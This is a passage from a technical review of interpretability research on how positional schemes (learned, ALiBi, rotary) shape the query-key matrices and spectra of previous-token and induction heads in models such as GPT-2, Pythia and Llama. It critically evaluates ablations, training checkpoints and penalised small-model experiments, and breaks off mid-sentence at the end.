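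ρ is not yet a detector for previous-token heads. Bento describes it as a measure of capacity, because a head with a high ρ may still not depend on position for the inputs it receives. ρ also treats all input directions alike, whereas the heads studied by Cheng and colleagues depend on one direction that all tokens share. Δ = 1 is only one of the distances in the average, so a head tuned to much longer distances can also score high. Values from different model families are not directly comparable, because Pythia's unrotated coordinates would enlarge M without adding to the difference, and a larger rotary base or a longer context would change ρ for the same W_Q and W_K.

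## Seven models compared by the spectrum of their query-key matrices

Bento's probe restores the rotation before measuring, but Hengyu Li measured the query-key matrix M alone. Li compared previous-token heads in seven models with three positional schemes by M's spectrum (its eigenvalues). In the rotary models, the strongest previous-token heads have eigenvalues with larger imaginary parts than most heads in the same model, while in the other models they have smaller imaginary parts than most. The preprint has a single author and the comparison has only seven data points, so an independent replication would be valuable.

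### The directional and rotational fractions

The directional fraction compares the size of M's antisymmetric part with the size of M. The rotational fraction uses the eigenvalues λ instead:

rotational fraction = Σ |Im λ| / Σ |λ|.

A real eigenvalue is a factor by which M stretches or flips some direction. Complex eigenvalues come in pairs, and each pair corresponds to a plane in which M rotates and stretches vectors. The rotational fraction is 0 if all eigenvalues are real and 1 if they are all purely imaginary.

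| Matrix | Rows | Directional fraction | Eigenvalues | Rotational fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | (1, 0), (0, 1) | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Turn | (1, 1), (−1, 1) | 0.71 | 1 + i, 1 − i | 0.71 |
| Shear | (1, 4), (0, 1) | 0.67 | 1, 1 | 0 |

The antisymmetric part of the shear has the entries 2 and −2, so its size (the square root of the sum of squared entries) is √8. The whole matrix has size √18, so the ratio is 0.67. The turn and the shear are about equally far from symmetric, but the shear has no rotation. Its large entry couples the query's first coordinate with the key's second, and no comparable entry couples the query's second coordinate with the key's first. A head can therefore have a low rotational fraction without being symmetric.

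Transposing M changes neither fraction, so neither shows the direction in which a head attends. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) gives a general theorem about this insensitivity to direction. Li labelled the heads by their behaviour, using the usual previous-token score.

### What a random matrix scores

Both fractions are high even for a random, untrained matrix. The two parts of a random M are equally large on average, because the sum and the difference of two independent entries with mean zero have the same average square. The norm of each part is therefore about 1/√2, or 0.707, of the norm of M.

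For a closer comparison, Li kept each GPT-2 head's singular values and randomised its directions. This null gave a directional fraction of 0.707 and a rotational fraction of 0.608. The rotational fraction is close to 2/π (about 0.64), the value that eigenvalues spread evenly around the complex plane would give. A finite random matrix also has some real eigenvalues, which lower the average.

A head with a directional fraction of 0.6 is more symmetric than chance, though it may look strongly directional. In GPT-2, 141 of the 144 heads differ from the null by more than two standard deviations on at least one of the fractions, so training does affect them. Li computed nulls for every head only in GPT-2 and compared models using raw values. Ranking heads within each model avoids most of the problems this causes.

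### Whole layers show the training objective more clearly than the positional scheme

An earlier study measured the same split for entire layers. Saponati, Sager and colleagues (2025), in *The underlying structures of self-attention*, added up the query-key matrices of all heads in a layer and computed a symmetry score, which is 1 for a symmetric matrix, −1 for an antisymmetric one and about 0 for a random one. It equals 1 minus twice the square of the directional fraction. (Their printed formula has an extra factor of 2, which would double the range they state, so the conversions below follow the stated range.)

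| Model | Positions | Training | Median symmetry score | Equivalent directional fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Learned | Both directions | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| ModernBERT-base | Rotary | Both directions | 0.18 | 0.64 |
| GPT-2 | Learned | Causal | 0.15 | 0.65 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned | Causal | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Llama 2 13B | Rotary | Causal | 0.17 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3 8B | Rotary | Causal | 0.00 | 0.71 |

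Saponati and colleagues attribute the high scores of models like BERT to training in both directions. If each of two tokens helps to predict the other, their contributions to M are roughly transposes of each other, so their sum is roughly symmetric. In causal training, only the earlier token helps to predict the later one. Saponati and colleagues also trained one BERT architecture both ways with the same learned position vectors. The bidirectional version became more symmetric, which is good evidence that the objective has an effect when the positional scheme is held fixed. All seven of Li's models are causal, so the objective cannot explain the differences between them.

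The scores of the causal models in the table do not divide by positional scheme, since Llama 2 13B scores about the same as GPT-2. Rotary embeddings might reduce symmetry in bidirectional models, given ModernBERT's low score, but ModernBERT differs from BERT in many other ways. A sum over a whole layer can also hide the few heads that attend by position.

The directional fraction is different from the "directionality score" of Saponati and colleagues, which compares the total length of M's unusually long rows with that of its unusually long columns.

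### The strongest previous-token heads

Li ranked all the heads in each model by rotational fraction and found the positions of the five heads with the highest previous-token scores in that ranking. The last column gives the median of those five positions. A value of 0.89 means about 89% of the model's heads have a lower rotational fraction.

| Model | Positional scheme | Heads | Entries per query | Median percentile of the top five |
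|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Learned | 144 | 64 | 0.21 |
| OPT-1.3B | Learned | 768 | 64 | 0.23 |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | Learned | 384 | 128 | 0.14 |
| BLOOM-1b1 | ALiBi | 384 | 96 | 0.26 |
| Pythia-410M | Rotary, 25% | 384 | 64 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-1.4B | Rotary, 25% | 384 | 128 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3-8B | Rotary, 100% | 1,024 | 128 | 0.79 |

The three rotary models are all at 0.79 or above, and the other four are at 0.26 or below. If the positional scheme had nothing to do with this, any three of the seven models would be equally likely to rank highest. There are 35 ways to choose three models from seven, so the chance that the rotary models would take the top three places is 1/35, or 0.029. This is the smallest p-value possible with three models in one group and four in the other.

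Comparing individual heads gives a much smaller p-value, 2.5 × 10⁻⁵, but Li treats it as descriptive only. Heads in one model share training data, layers and the rest of the training run. Any peculiarity of Pythia's training could affect all of its heads, and measuring more of them would not reveal it. Even for estimates within a single model, Li found that the grouping of heads into layers inflates the variance by a factor of 3.6 to 6.9, so 384 heads carry about as much information as 56 to 107 independent ones.

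The p-value of 1/35 slightly overstates the evidence. The two Pythia models come from one family and share a training recipe, and counting them once leaves two rotary families out of six, for a p-value of 1/15, or 0.067. The test is also one-sided, so allowing for the opposite result would double the p-value. Li registered some predictions in advance, but the preprint does not list this comparison among them.

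The pattern is more stable than it might seem from these numbers. The two groups remain completely separate if one uses the top 1, 3 or 10 heads instead of the top 5, or leaves out any one model. The permutation test also doesn't account for the size of the gap between 0.26 and 0.79, which is unlikely to be noise.

### Why a correlation over all heads misleads

Li also correlated the rotational fraction with the previous-token score over all the heads in each model, and the difference between schemes largely disappeared. The partial correlation in the last column controls for the directional fraction.

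| Model | Directional fraction and previous-token score | Rotational fraction and previous-token score | Partial correlation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | +0.47 | +0.29 | −0.21 (−0.51 to +0.08) |
| OPT-1.3B | +0.08 | +0.28 | +0.35 (+0.19 to +0.48) |
| GPT-Neo-1.3B | +0.35 | +0.41 | +0.20 (+0.07 to +0.33) |
| BLOOM-1b1 | +0.13 | +0.25 | +0.34 (+0.22 to +0.47) |
| Pythia-410M | +0.57 | +0.62 | +0.35 (+0.21 to +0.47) |
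| Pythia-1.4B | +0.31 | +0.60 | +0.50 (+0.38 to +0.59) |
| Llama-3-8B | +0.32 | +0.38 | +0.33 (+0.21 to +0.45) |

OPT and BLOOM have about the same partial correlations as Pythia-410M and Llama. But these are rank correlations, which weight every head equally, and most heads have previous-token scores near zero. The result is therefore dominated by small differences among these heads, such as 0.01 versus 0.02, that hardly matter for their function.

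Suppose a hypothetical model has 100 heads. In 95 weak heads, the rotational fraction rises steadily with the previous-token score, but the five strongest previous-token heads have the five lowest rotational fractions. The rank correlation over all 100 heads is still +0.71.

The pattern is similar in GPT-2, where the partial correlation is +0.25 among heads with a previous-token score of at most 0.05 and −0.63 among the rest. In OPT, the overall figure of +0.35 comes entirely from weak heads, and the value among plausible previous-token heads is −0.18.

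The contrast between schemes also depends on the cut-off used to define previous-token heads. Li compared heads above a cut-off with those below it, using a measure that runs from −1 (every head above the cut-off has a lower rotational fraction than every head below it) to +1 (every head above has a higher one). At a cut-off of 0.2, the two Pythia models score +0.44 and +0.60 and GPT-2 scores −0.39, but OPT (−0.11) and GPT-Neo (+0.13) are indistinguishable from zero. At a looser cut-off of 0.1, GPT-Neo reaches +0.34, slightly more than Llama's +0.29. The finding therefore applies to the few strongest heads in each model, and using it to classify moderate previous-token heads would often produce errors.

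### Are GPT-2's strongest heads symmetric?

Li's descriptions of GPT-2 seem to conflict. Over all 144 heads, the previous-token score rises with the directional fraction (+0.47), so previous-token heads count as directional. Yet Li calls the strongest previous-token heads symmetric and "content-like".

The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Five heads can depart from a trend across 144, as the invented example showed. The measures also differ, since the correlation uses the directional fraction and the percentile of 0.21 refers to the rotational fraction. A head whose M resembles the shear would be high on one and low on the other.

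The word "symmetric" is harder to defend. Li supports it with the share of total eigenvalue magnitude from positive eigenvalues, which is between 0.46 and 0.57 for the strongest heads in the models with learned positions. If "positive" refers to the real part, a random matrix averages 0.5, since M and −M are equally likely. A head that matched content in every direction would score 1, so these heads look closer to chance than to content matching.

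Li's own ablation supports the same conclusion. Li replaced the M of one GPT-2 head at a time with either its symmetric or its antisymmetric part. On ordinary text, removing the symmetric part raised the loss by 2.60 summed over all heads, while removing the antisymmetric part raised it by 0.39, and by no more than 0.02 for any one head. On an induction task, however, removing the antisymmetric part of the previous-token head L4H11 raised the loss by about 50%. If that head's M were truly symmetric, its antisymmetric part would be zero, and removing it would not have changed the loss.

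The largest effect was in head 1 of layer 5, an induction head, where the loss rose from 0.21 to 1.77. For two other well-known induction heads, it rose by only 0.03. Neither fraction predicted which heads would need their antisymmetric part.

A matrix like the shear could reconcile these results. L4H11 seems to rely on information from earlier heads, so its query may encode the previous token in one set of directions, while the key encodes the token at its own position in another. M could link the first set to the second but not the second to the first. If the two sets do not overlap, this link has a directional fraction of 0.71 and adds nothing to the eigenvalues, so the rotational fraction depends on whatever else M contains. L4H11 could then be directional without being rotational, and would still need its antisymmetric part. The same reasoning fits an induction head, which matches a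 token to positions labeled as preceded by that token. Nobody appears to have tested this explanation.

Li's explanation is that heads in these models match adjacent position vectors. This may be right for some heads that use low frequencies, but it fits L4H11 less well, because that head still attended to the previous token after an experimenter blurred the position table.

Jamil and Kapadia (2026), in *The Routing and Filtering Structure of Attention*, ran much the same ablation on every head of GPT-2 Large at once. They call the antisymmetric part of the attention scores "routing" and the symmetric part "filtering". Removing all routing raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 14 to 985, and removing all filtering raised it to 12,034. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so the loss rose by about 4.2 and 6.7 respectively.

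Both studies find the symmetric part more important. But the antisymmetric part matters much more in GPT-2 Large than Li's total of 0.39 for GPT-2 small suggests. A likely reason is that other heads can compensate when only one loses its antisymmetric part, though the models and test texts also differ. Some of the damage in both studies may also be artificial. Making a score symmetric averages it with the score for the reverse order, where the key comes after the query, and a causal model never uses such scores in training.

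### What "rotational" means in a rotary model

The strongest previous-token heads in the rotary models have directional fractions of about 0.70 and rotational fractions of about 0.61, almost exactly the values for random directions. These heads rank high because the other heads have lower fractions, with median rotational fractions of 0.40 to 0.45.

Li compared the Pythia heads with random matrices that had the same singular values. In Pythia-410M, the previous-token heads ranged from 0.1 standard deviations below the random average to 5.0 above it, while the median head was 11 below. In Pythia-1.4B, the previous-token heads were typically 3.7 standard deviations below the average, and the median head was 13.9 below. So a few heads may have learned some extra rotation in M, but most of the contrast between previous-token heads and other heads comes from the symmetry the other heads have acquired.

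This makes sense because a rotary head can use the phase to attend to the previous token, whereas a GPT-2 head has to use M to do this. Training therefore puts little pressure on a rotary head's M to have any particular structure.

Jamil and Kapadia found independently that most heads in Pythia-410M lean towards symmetry. Using six short passages of text, they divided the size of the antisymmetric part of each head's scores by the size of the symmetric part. The median ratio was 0.39 in Pythia-410M and just under 0.7 across the GPT-2 models, so by this measure a typical Pythia head is more symmetric than a typical GPT-2 head. The antisymmetric part was the larger one in only 17 of Pythia's 384 heads. Pythia's strongest previous-token heads are nevertheless among its most rotational.

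Jamil and Kapadia's ratios are not on the same scale as fractions of M, because if all token vectors share a component, it adds the same amount to every pair's score, which counts as symmetric. They also do not specify whether they took Pythia's queries and keys before or after the rotation. In GPT-2, Li found a correlation of 0.66 between the directional fraction of M and the asymmetry of scores on real text, so the two measures are related but not interchangeable.

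### Controls for the rotary phase

If M does not contain the phase, it is not obvious why M's rotational fraction should be connected with the phase. Li examined the connection using two summaries of each head's rotary weights. The first, the phase share, is the proportion of the rotary part that lies in the matrices Im(M_t). The second, the frequency centroid, shows whether that phase lies mainly in fast or slow pairs.

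The phase share correlates with the previous-token score at +0.53 in Pythia-410M, +0.42 in Pythia-1.4B and +0.50 in Llama. Li then controlled for both summaries and recomputed the partial correlation between the rotational fraction and the previous-token score. If the rotational fraction is a proxy for the phase, this correlation should shrink.

| Model | Partial correlation | With phase controls | Reduction, main method | Reduction, fully rank-based method |
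|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | +0.35 | +0.14 | 61% | 47% |
| Pythia-1.4B | +0.50 | +0.31 | 38% | 10% |
| Llama-3-8B | +0.33 | +0.006 | about 98% | 70% |

The correlation shrinks in every case, but the amount depends heavily on the model and the method. Li's list of contributions gives a reduction of 47% to 61% for models with 25% rotation, but this range covers only Pythia-410M and omits the weaker results for Pythia-1.4B. The control that reduces the correlation also differs between models. In Pythia it is the phase share, and the frequency centroid alone has no effect. In Llama it is the frequency centroid, and controlling for the phase share alone leaves the correlation at +0.32. Li suggests that when all coordinates rotate, the location of the phase is more informative than its amount. That is plausible, but one fully rotary model is not enough to confirm it. All these quantities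 also come from the same weights, so shared variation between them does not establish a cause.

In the first of two placebo tests, Li applied the procedure to GPT-2, OPT and GPT-Neo, pairing coordinates as if these models used rotary embeddings. The fake phase shares had no significant correlation with the previous-token score (−0.14, −0.06 and −0.09), and controlling for the fake phase removed only 4% to 22% of the partial correlation. So the procedure does not automatically produce a large reduction.

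The other placebo is the shuffle mentioned earlier, which scrambles the pairing and frequencies of the rotated coordinates in the two Pythia models. The shuffled controls still reduced the correlation by 31% to 38% on average, although shuffling should remove most of the effect if the exact pairing mattered. In Pythia-410M, the true pairing reduced the correlation by 61%, and about one shuffle in 50 did at least as well (p = 0.039 from 50 shuffles). In Pythia-1.4B, the true pairing reduced it by 38%, which was not significantly different from the shuffled controls (p = 0.12).

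Much of the connection therefore seems to come from how a head uses its rotated coordinates as a group, however they are paired. This is only weak evidence for the more specific claim that M's eigenvalues reflect the rotation in each pair. Li reports the shuffle test only for Pythia. Llama would be a good model to repeat it on because all of its coordinates rotate, which removes the distinction between rotated and unrotated ones. Removing the phase from individual heads tests its effect more directly.

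### Other possible causes

GPT-Neo-1.3B and Pythia-1.4B are the most closely matched pair among the seven models. EleutherAI trained both on the Pile, and both are about the same size, use LayerNorm and have 384 heads with 128 entries per query. Their percentiles are 0.14 and 0.85, so training data, head size and normalisation are unlikely to explain the gap. The models do differ in other ways. GPT-Neo restricts every other layer to local attention, and Pythia runs its attention and MLP steps in parallel.

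Other comparisons support this. GPT-2, OPT and Pythia-410M all have 64 entries per query, yet only Pythia-410M has a high percentile. Llama is the only one of the seven that uses RMSNorm, a normalisation that does not subtract the mean, but the Pythia models use LayerNorm and still resemble Llama. Model size doesn't explain the difference either, because OPT-1.3B is larger than Pythia-410M and about as large as Pythia-1.4B.

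Depth may explain part of the difference between GPT-2 and Pythia. Jamil and Kapadia found that the antisymmetric share of the scores declines with depth in both, then rises again in the last layers. The strongest previous-token heads in the two Pythia models are in layers 5 and 1 of 24, so they might rank high partly because they are early. Depth cannot explain the whole difference, since L4H11 is also fairly early in GPT-2 and ranks low. Ranking heads within layers would show how much of the difference remains after accounting for depth.

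The ALiBi result comes from BLOOM-1b1 alone. Li considers ALiBi the cleanest test because its penalty supplies position outside M, so M needs no positional structure. But this does not explain why BLOOM's previous-token heads rank low, since they could have stayed close to random, like those of the rotary models. They may rank low because M suppresses the current token by giving low scores to matching tokens, the symmetric mechanism suggested earlier for BLOOM. With only one model, the comparison also cannot separate the effect of ALiBi from that of BLOOM's multilingual training data. MPT and Falcon-RW also use ALiBi and would be natural additions, while Li suggests Qwen or Mistral as a second fully rotary family.

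## Ablation and training experiments that vary the positional mechanism

Researchers can separate the positional scheme from the other differences between pretrained families by altering the positional mechanism inside one model, or by training small models that differ only in their scheme. Li did both, but nobody appears to have repeated these experiments. Other groups have trained models under several schemes and recorded how the heads behave, without analysing M.

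### Removing the rotary phase from single heads

Li removed the rotary phase from one head at a time by setting the matrices Im(M_t) to zero, then measured the model's loss on an induction task. The rotary phase supplies the sine part of the attention score. Li tested every head in Pythia-410M, Pythia-1.4B and Llama-3-8B. In each model, the head where removing the phase had the largest effect on loss also had the highest or second-highest previous-token score.

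| Model | Head | Rank by previous-token score | Induction loss | Loss without the phase | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | L5H2 | 1 of 384 | 0.52 | 2.24 | 59%, then 11% |
| Pythia-1.4B | L1H11 | 1 of 384 | 0.56 | 1.11 | 57%, then 33% |
| Llama-3-8B | L14H26 | 2 of 1,024 | 0.30 | 0.91 | 74%, then 40% |

The last column converts each loss into a probability (the exponential of minus the loss). Even in Pythia-410M, the correct token keeps a typical probability of 11%, far above the roughly 1 in 50,000 from guessing across the whole vocabulary, so Li's abstract overstates the effect when it describes it as eliminating induction.

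Li had predicted that the largest effects would fall on strong previous-token heads. Three heads picked at random would rank this high with a probability of only about 10⁻⁸, so coincidence is an implausible explanation. However, any large change to these heads might have damaged induction, and Li does not report the effect of removing the cosine part or a random part of the same size. The experiment therefore shows that these heads cannot function properly with the cosine part alone, but it does not show that the phase matters more than the rest of the score.

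In Pythia-410M, Li measured how strongly the directions each head writes to overlap with the directions later heads read from. For each of three induction heads, L5H2 had the largest overlap of the 128 to 176 earlier heads, which supports the idea that L5H2 feeds the induction circuit.

Removing the phase changed the induction loss by less than 0.01 for 92% to 99% of the heads, and the effect was close to zero even for other heads with previous-token scores above 0.5. Li attributes this to redundancy, meaning that other heads can take over. The altered heads might instead serve some purpose other than induction, or attend to the previous token without needing the phase. The induction loss cannot distinguish between these explanations. Measuring each altered head's attention to the previous token would be a more direct test.

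In Llama, the head with the highest previous-token score is in the first layer, which Li considers too early to feed induction. This explanation is not convincing on its own, because induction circuits in two-layer models use first-layer previous-token heads, and the critical head in Pythia-1.4B is in the second layer.

This ablation leaves M unchanged, because M contains only the real parts of the M_t. That is the most useful fact about it for weight analysis, since it means no statistic of M can detect the ablation. L5H2 has a rotational fraction of 0.61 both before and after the ablation disables it. This also limits what the ablation can show about the spectral signature. Li concludes that the phase behind the rotational fraction has a causal role, but the fraction is computed from M, which the ablation did not alter.

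### When the signature appears during training

EleutherAI published many intermediate checkpoints of its Pythia models, so researchers can follow a head from its random starting weights. Li examined 22 checkpoints each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, from step 0 to step 143,000, or about 300 billion tokens. At step 0, every head matched the random null, with a median rotational fraction of 0.61 and a phase share of 0.500. Random starting weights should give these values, so the match mainly confirms that Li computed the null correctly.

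Little changed over the first half billion tokens, and then previous-token behaviour appeared abruptly. In both models, the head that became the previous-token head scored 0.37 at step 512, after about one billion tokens, and 0.95 at step 1,000, after about two billion. Induction and the connections between previous-token and induction heads developed between one and four billion tokens.

The phase share of the head that became the previous-token head rose at the same time. At step 512, only 3% to 4% of the heads in its model had a lower phase share, but by step 1,000, 90% to 99% did. These percentiles make the change look larger than it was, because the head's phase share reached only 0.578 by the end of training. There are no public checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so we cannot tell from them whether the weights or the behaviour changed first.

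The signature in M took much longer to develop. Between 4 billion and 300 billion tokens, the median rotational fraction fell from 0.61 to 0.40 in one model and 0.45 in the other, while the previous-token heads stayed near the random level. The previous-token heads therefore rank high because other heads changed, well after the previous-token heads had started working. Ranking heads by rotational fraction at step 1,000 would probably reveal little, even though the previous-token score was already 0.95.

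Before downloading any checkpoints, Li registered the question of whether a head's spectrum predicts that it will become the previous-token head, and found that it does not. Li could identify the head only by looking back from the final checkpoint, and halfway through formation its phase share was lower than that of almost every other head. The close agreement between the two models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because EleutherAI trained them on the same data in the same order.

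Urrutia, Sanchez Macias and colleagues (2026), in *Positional versus Symbolic Attention Heads*, found a similar link between specialised heads and learning in a rotary model with 12 layers and one head per layer. In one task, the model must report the letter it reaches by following up to four numbers, each of which gives the distance to step back. The model learned the one-step problems first and the longer ones later, as more positional heads appeared. By the time accuracy peaked, each head was either clearly positional or clearly symbolic. Symbolic heads follow particular tokens wherever those tokens appear. The researchers classified heads by how attention changed when they rearranged the tokens, which does not show when the weights changed.

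*Decoupling Positional and Symbolic Attention Behavior in Transformers* (2025), an earlier study by several of the same researchers, reports that restricting which rotary frequencies a model can use changes its pattern of accuracy. This supports a causal role for the frequencies but does not identify a signature in M.

### Training with parts of the weights suppressed

A head may depend on its rotary phase only because training happened to produce that solution. To test whether the phase is necessary, Li trained small models while penalising the relevant parts of the weights. The models have two attention layers, each with four 32-dimensional heads, and no MLPs.

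Each training sequence has its own random rule that assigns a successor to every token. The next token follows the rule 90% of the time and is random otherwise. Since the rule changes with every sequence, a model cannot memorise it and needs an induction circuit instead.

Li trained models with learned or rotary positions, with and without a penalty on the antisymmetric part of M. Li also trained rotary models with a penalty on the phase share instead. The first penalty reduced the directional fraction to between 0.004 and 0.006, and the second reduced the phase share to roughly zero. The table gives the average number of training steps before the circuit formed, across five random seeds per condition. The approximate values are calculated from the ratios Li reports.

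| Positions | Penalty | Steps until the circuit formed | Relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | None | 600 | 1 |
| Learned | Antisymmetric part of M | 1,740 | 2.9 |
| Rotary | None | 940 | 1 |
| Rotary | Antisymmetric part of M | about 1,560 | 1.66 |
| Rotary | Phase | about 1,320 | about 1.4 |

Every model still formed the circuit and reached the lowest loss the task allows. The delays were large compared with the variation between seeds. In three of the four planned comparisons, every model in the slower group took longer than every model in the faster one, which gives the smallest p-value possible with five models on each side (1/252, or 0.004). In the fourth comparison, for the phase penalty, the groups overlapped slightly.

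The models with rotary positions and a symmetric M show the confound most clearly. Their previous-token heads had directional fractions of about 0.005, compared with 0.71 for a random matrix, yet their position kernels were indistinguishable from those of freely trained rotary models. The preference for the previous token came from the phase, which the penalty did not affect. An analyst looking only at the directional fraction would see an almost perfectly symmetric matrix and could mistake the head for a content matcher.

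Models with rotary positions but without the phase also developed previous-token heads, though with a different kernel. A kernel made only of cosines has the same value at Δ and −Δ, so it gives the next token the same score as the previous one. The causal mask hides the next token, so the kernel only has to score the previous token above the current one and those further back. Cosines with opposite signs can do this. For example, 2.6 cos(0.56Δ) − cos Δ equals 1.60 at Δ = 0, 1.66 at Δ = 1 and 1.55 at Δ = 2. It rises even higher at Δ = 9, so a real head would need additional frequencies to remove that second peak.

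This also explains why removing the phase was so damaging in the pretrained models. Training had tuned their cosine parts to work with the sine parts, and the ablation did not let them adjust.

In models with learned positions and a symmetric M, two positions get the same positional score in either order, so the previous-token heads must also rely on the mask to exclude the next token. Learning this solution took nearly three times as long. Li infers that the usual, faster solution under learned positions is "antisymmetric embedding-matching".

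That conclusion conflicts with Li's explanation of GPT-2's low rotational fractions, which treats matching adjacent position vectors as a symmetric operation. The result from the small models agrees better with the derivation for sinusoidal encodings, where the antisymmetric part moves the peak from the current token to the previous one. Li answers that pretrained models reach a symmetric profile after training on about a thousand times more data. There is no evidence of such a shift in the small models, and the evidence that GPT-2's strongest heads are symmetric is weak.

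### Failed predictions and other explanations for the delays

Li registered four predictions before training the penalised models:

- The prediction about the free models held, with learned positions forming the circuit sooner than rotary ones.
- The strong form of the prediction about removing the phase failed, because the circuit formed anyway after a modest delay.
- The prediction about forcing symmetry under learned positions failed in the opposite direction. This turned out to be the most costly constraint, which Li calls the largest surprise.
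- The prediction about forcing symmetry under rotary positions was half right. The phase did preserve the kernel, but the circuit still took longer to form.

Li uses one-sided significance tests for a delay in all four comparisons, including the one where the result went against the prediction. Doubling that comparison's p-value gives 0.008, so the delay remains convincing.

The reason for the delays is less certain. A penalty adds an objective that competes with learning the task, so it might slow training whatever it targets. A penalty of similar strength on an irrelevant part of the weights would have tested this, but Li does not report one. Some of the delay could also come from the induction heads, which match the current token to positions that carry information about the token before them. A symmetric M may make this matching harder to learn.

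In a follow-up note, Li encouraged the symmetric solution under learned positions instead of penalising the alternative, and formation time increased by a factor of only 1.3. The factor of 2.9 is therefore not inherent to building the circuit with a symmetric M, and seems to depend considerably on the method.

The experiments still support Li's main conclusion that the spectral signature arises by default but is not required. A positional scheme makes some solutions easier to find, but a model can implement the same behaviour with quite different weights. Nobody appears to have pretrained a large model with these penalties, so it is unknown how strongly the scheme determines the solution in one.

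### Comparing schemes on other tasks

An independent study also found that small models develop previous-token heads less readily with rotary embeddings. Huang, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Multimodal In-Context Learning*, trained two-layer models on sequences of eight labelled examples followed by an unlabelled one. The test examples came from classes absent from training, so the models had to find the matching example and copy its label.

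Huang and colleagues found that switching from absolute positions to rotary embeddings lowered accuracy markedly and made the previous-token and induction patterns less distinct. Training data with more classes, or with more examples of the same class in each sequence, could compensate. Li found a difference in training speed but not in final performance, whereas some of Huang's rotary models still did worse after training until they stopped improving. Huang and colleagues suspect that rotations provide a less direct cue for copying from a fixed distance. Their result makes it more likely that Li's gap between 600 and 940 steps reflects a real difference between the schemes, not a peculiarity of Li's task.

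*Contextual Counting* (Golkar, Bietti and colleagues, 2024) is an earlier example of different positional schemes leading to the same circuit. The researchers trained three small encoder-decoder models per configuration to count the ones inside each of four bracketed regions in a sequence of 512 symbols. The encoder and decoder each had one block with a single attention head. The best rotary model and the best model without positional encoding used the same circuit. The rotary model made little use of position because it relied on its slowest frequencies, which hardly rotate.

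Rotary models found this solution more often than models without positions. Models with learned absolute positions did worse, partly because their heads favoured particular locations that were irrelevant to the task. With ALiBi, a gentle slope gave results similar to having no positional encoding, while a steep one prevented the single head from attending far enough to count. Counting requires the model to ignore distance, so these results provide little evidence about previous-token heads. However, they show that a scheme can change how easily a model learns a circuit without changing the circuit itself.

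### One critical head or many

The positional scheme may also affect how many heads contribute to a positional task. In *Deconstructing Positional Information*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with six layers of 16 heads under six schemes: absolute position vectors, T5's relative biases, ALiBi, rotary embeddings, no positional encoding, and random position vectors. Each sequence contained two trigger words, and the model had to classify the distance between them. The researchers used a dataset of 100,000 examples and averaged results over five seeds.

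They then set the output of one head at a time to zero. In the rotary model, removing a single first-layer head lowered accuracy by about 60%, while removing any other had a negligible effect. The same pattern appeared in an eight-layer model, but not when a rotary model learned to count trigger words, a task in which position is irrelevant. Under ALiBi and relative biases, the effects were small and scattered across heads. Absolute positions produced several important heads in the early layers, along with others that mattered little.

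Gu and colleagues conclude that rotary embeddings inherently concentrate positional processing in one head. The comparison with ALiBi and relative biases is weak evidence for this, because the models using them performed poorly on the distance task. The model with relative biases failed completely, as did the one without positional encoding, which reached an accuracy of 3.5%. Removing a head from a model that has barely learned the task cannot show where the relevant computation takes place, because the model has little accuracy to lose.

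A better comparison is multi-head latent attention, used in DeepSeek's models, in which every head has both rotated and unrotated dimensions. A model with this design reached 88.3% on the distance task, close to the ordinary rotary model's 92.6%, but no single head was indispensable, so rotation doesn't always lead to a single critical head. On the counting task, it reached 97.4%, compared with 69.4% for the rotary model. The latent-attention model also compresses its vectors and has fewer heads in practice, so the unrotated dimensions may not be the only cause of these differences.

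Two further experiments clarify where the concentration comes from. When the researchers applied rotation to only one or two heads, accuracy stayed almost as high, so the task does not need more rotated heads. When they rotated only some of the heads, the critical head sometimes appeared in the second or third layer, and in some cases the first layer had none, so the scheme does not fix the critical head's location.

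Gu and colleagues also argue mathematically that one head gains a small early advantage, which grows as the learning signal passes back through the layers. For ALiBi, they prove that the corresponding signal can cancel out. But the proof uses a specially constructed batch of examples, and the signal may not cancel out on ordinary training data.

Li's phase ablation found one dominant head in each pretrained rotary model. This pattern is not specific to rotary models, because GPT-2, which uses learned positions, also had one head whose antisymmetric part mattered far more for induction than any other head's. Pretrained rotary models contain several strong previous-token heads too. A single critical head in a small model trained on one distance task is therefore a poor guide to how many positional heads to expect in Llama or Pythia.

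In a last experiment, Gu and colleagues removed the position vectors from the activations at each layer and compared the damage with that from removing random vectors of the same length. In the model with absolute positions, removing the position vectors consistently did more harm. In a model that combined absolute position vectors at the input with rotary embeddings, the difference disappeared after the second layer, which suggests that the deeper heads no longer relied on the added vectors. Applying M to those vectors would therefore reveal little about how the deeper heads use position, even though the vectors are part of the model's input.

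## How to put heads from different families on one scale

Statistics of the query-key matrix M leave out any position information that the model supplies elsewhere, so comparing heads across families requires a measure that includes it. The seven steps here produce such a measure. Their order matters because an early mistake carries through to every later step.

### Step 1: fold normalisation and biases into the weights

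A head receives normalised token vectors, so M must include the normalisation's learned gains. For models with LayerNorm, Li also replaces M with CMC, where C is the matrix that subtracts a vector's mean from each of its entries. Llama uses RMSNorm, which does not subtract the mean, so M for Llama needs only the gains.

Leaving out C can badly distort a comparison. If M has size 1 and a directional fraction of 0.71, adding a symmetric matrix of size 3 that acts only on the mean lowers the fraction to 0.22. In a LayerNorm model this addition changes no scores, because the normalised vectors have a mean of zero. Multiplying the sum by C on both sides removes the addition and restores 0.71. In an RMSNorm model the same addition would change the scores, so it would be a real part of the head.

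Query and key biases belong in this step too, as an extra column in each weight matrix. GPT-2 has them and Llama 3 does not, so omitting them would distort only the GPT-2 side of the comparison.

### Step 2: rebuild the model's own scores

Before interpreting the folded weights, an analyst should check that they reproduce some of the model's attention scores. Li's reconstructions match the model's scores to within 10⁻⁴ for models with learned positions. For a rotary model, the check must cover several nonzero distances, because M alone reproduces the score at Δ = 0.

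This matters because M does not determine what a rotary head does. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026), in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*, worked out which changes to the weights leave an attention layer's output the same for every input. If position enters through vectors added to the input, any invertible change of basis G between queries and keys will do. With rotary embeddings, the rotation R_Δ stands between the query and key weights, so G cancels only if it can move past the rotation:

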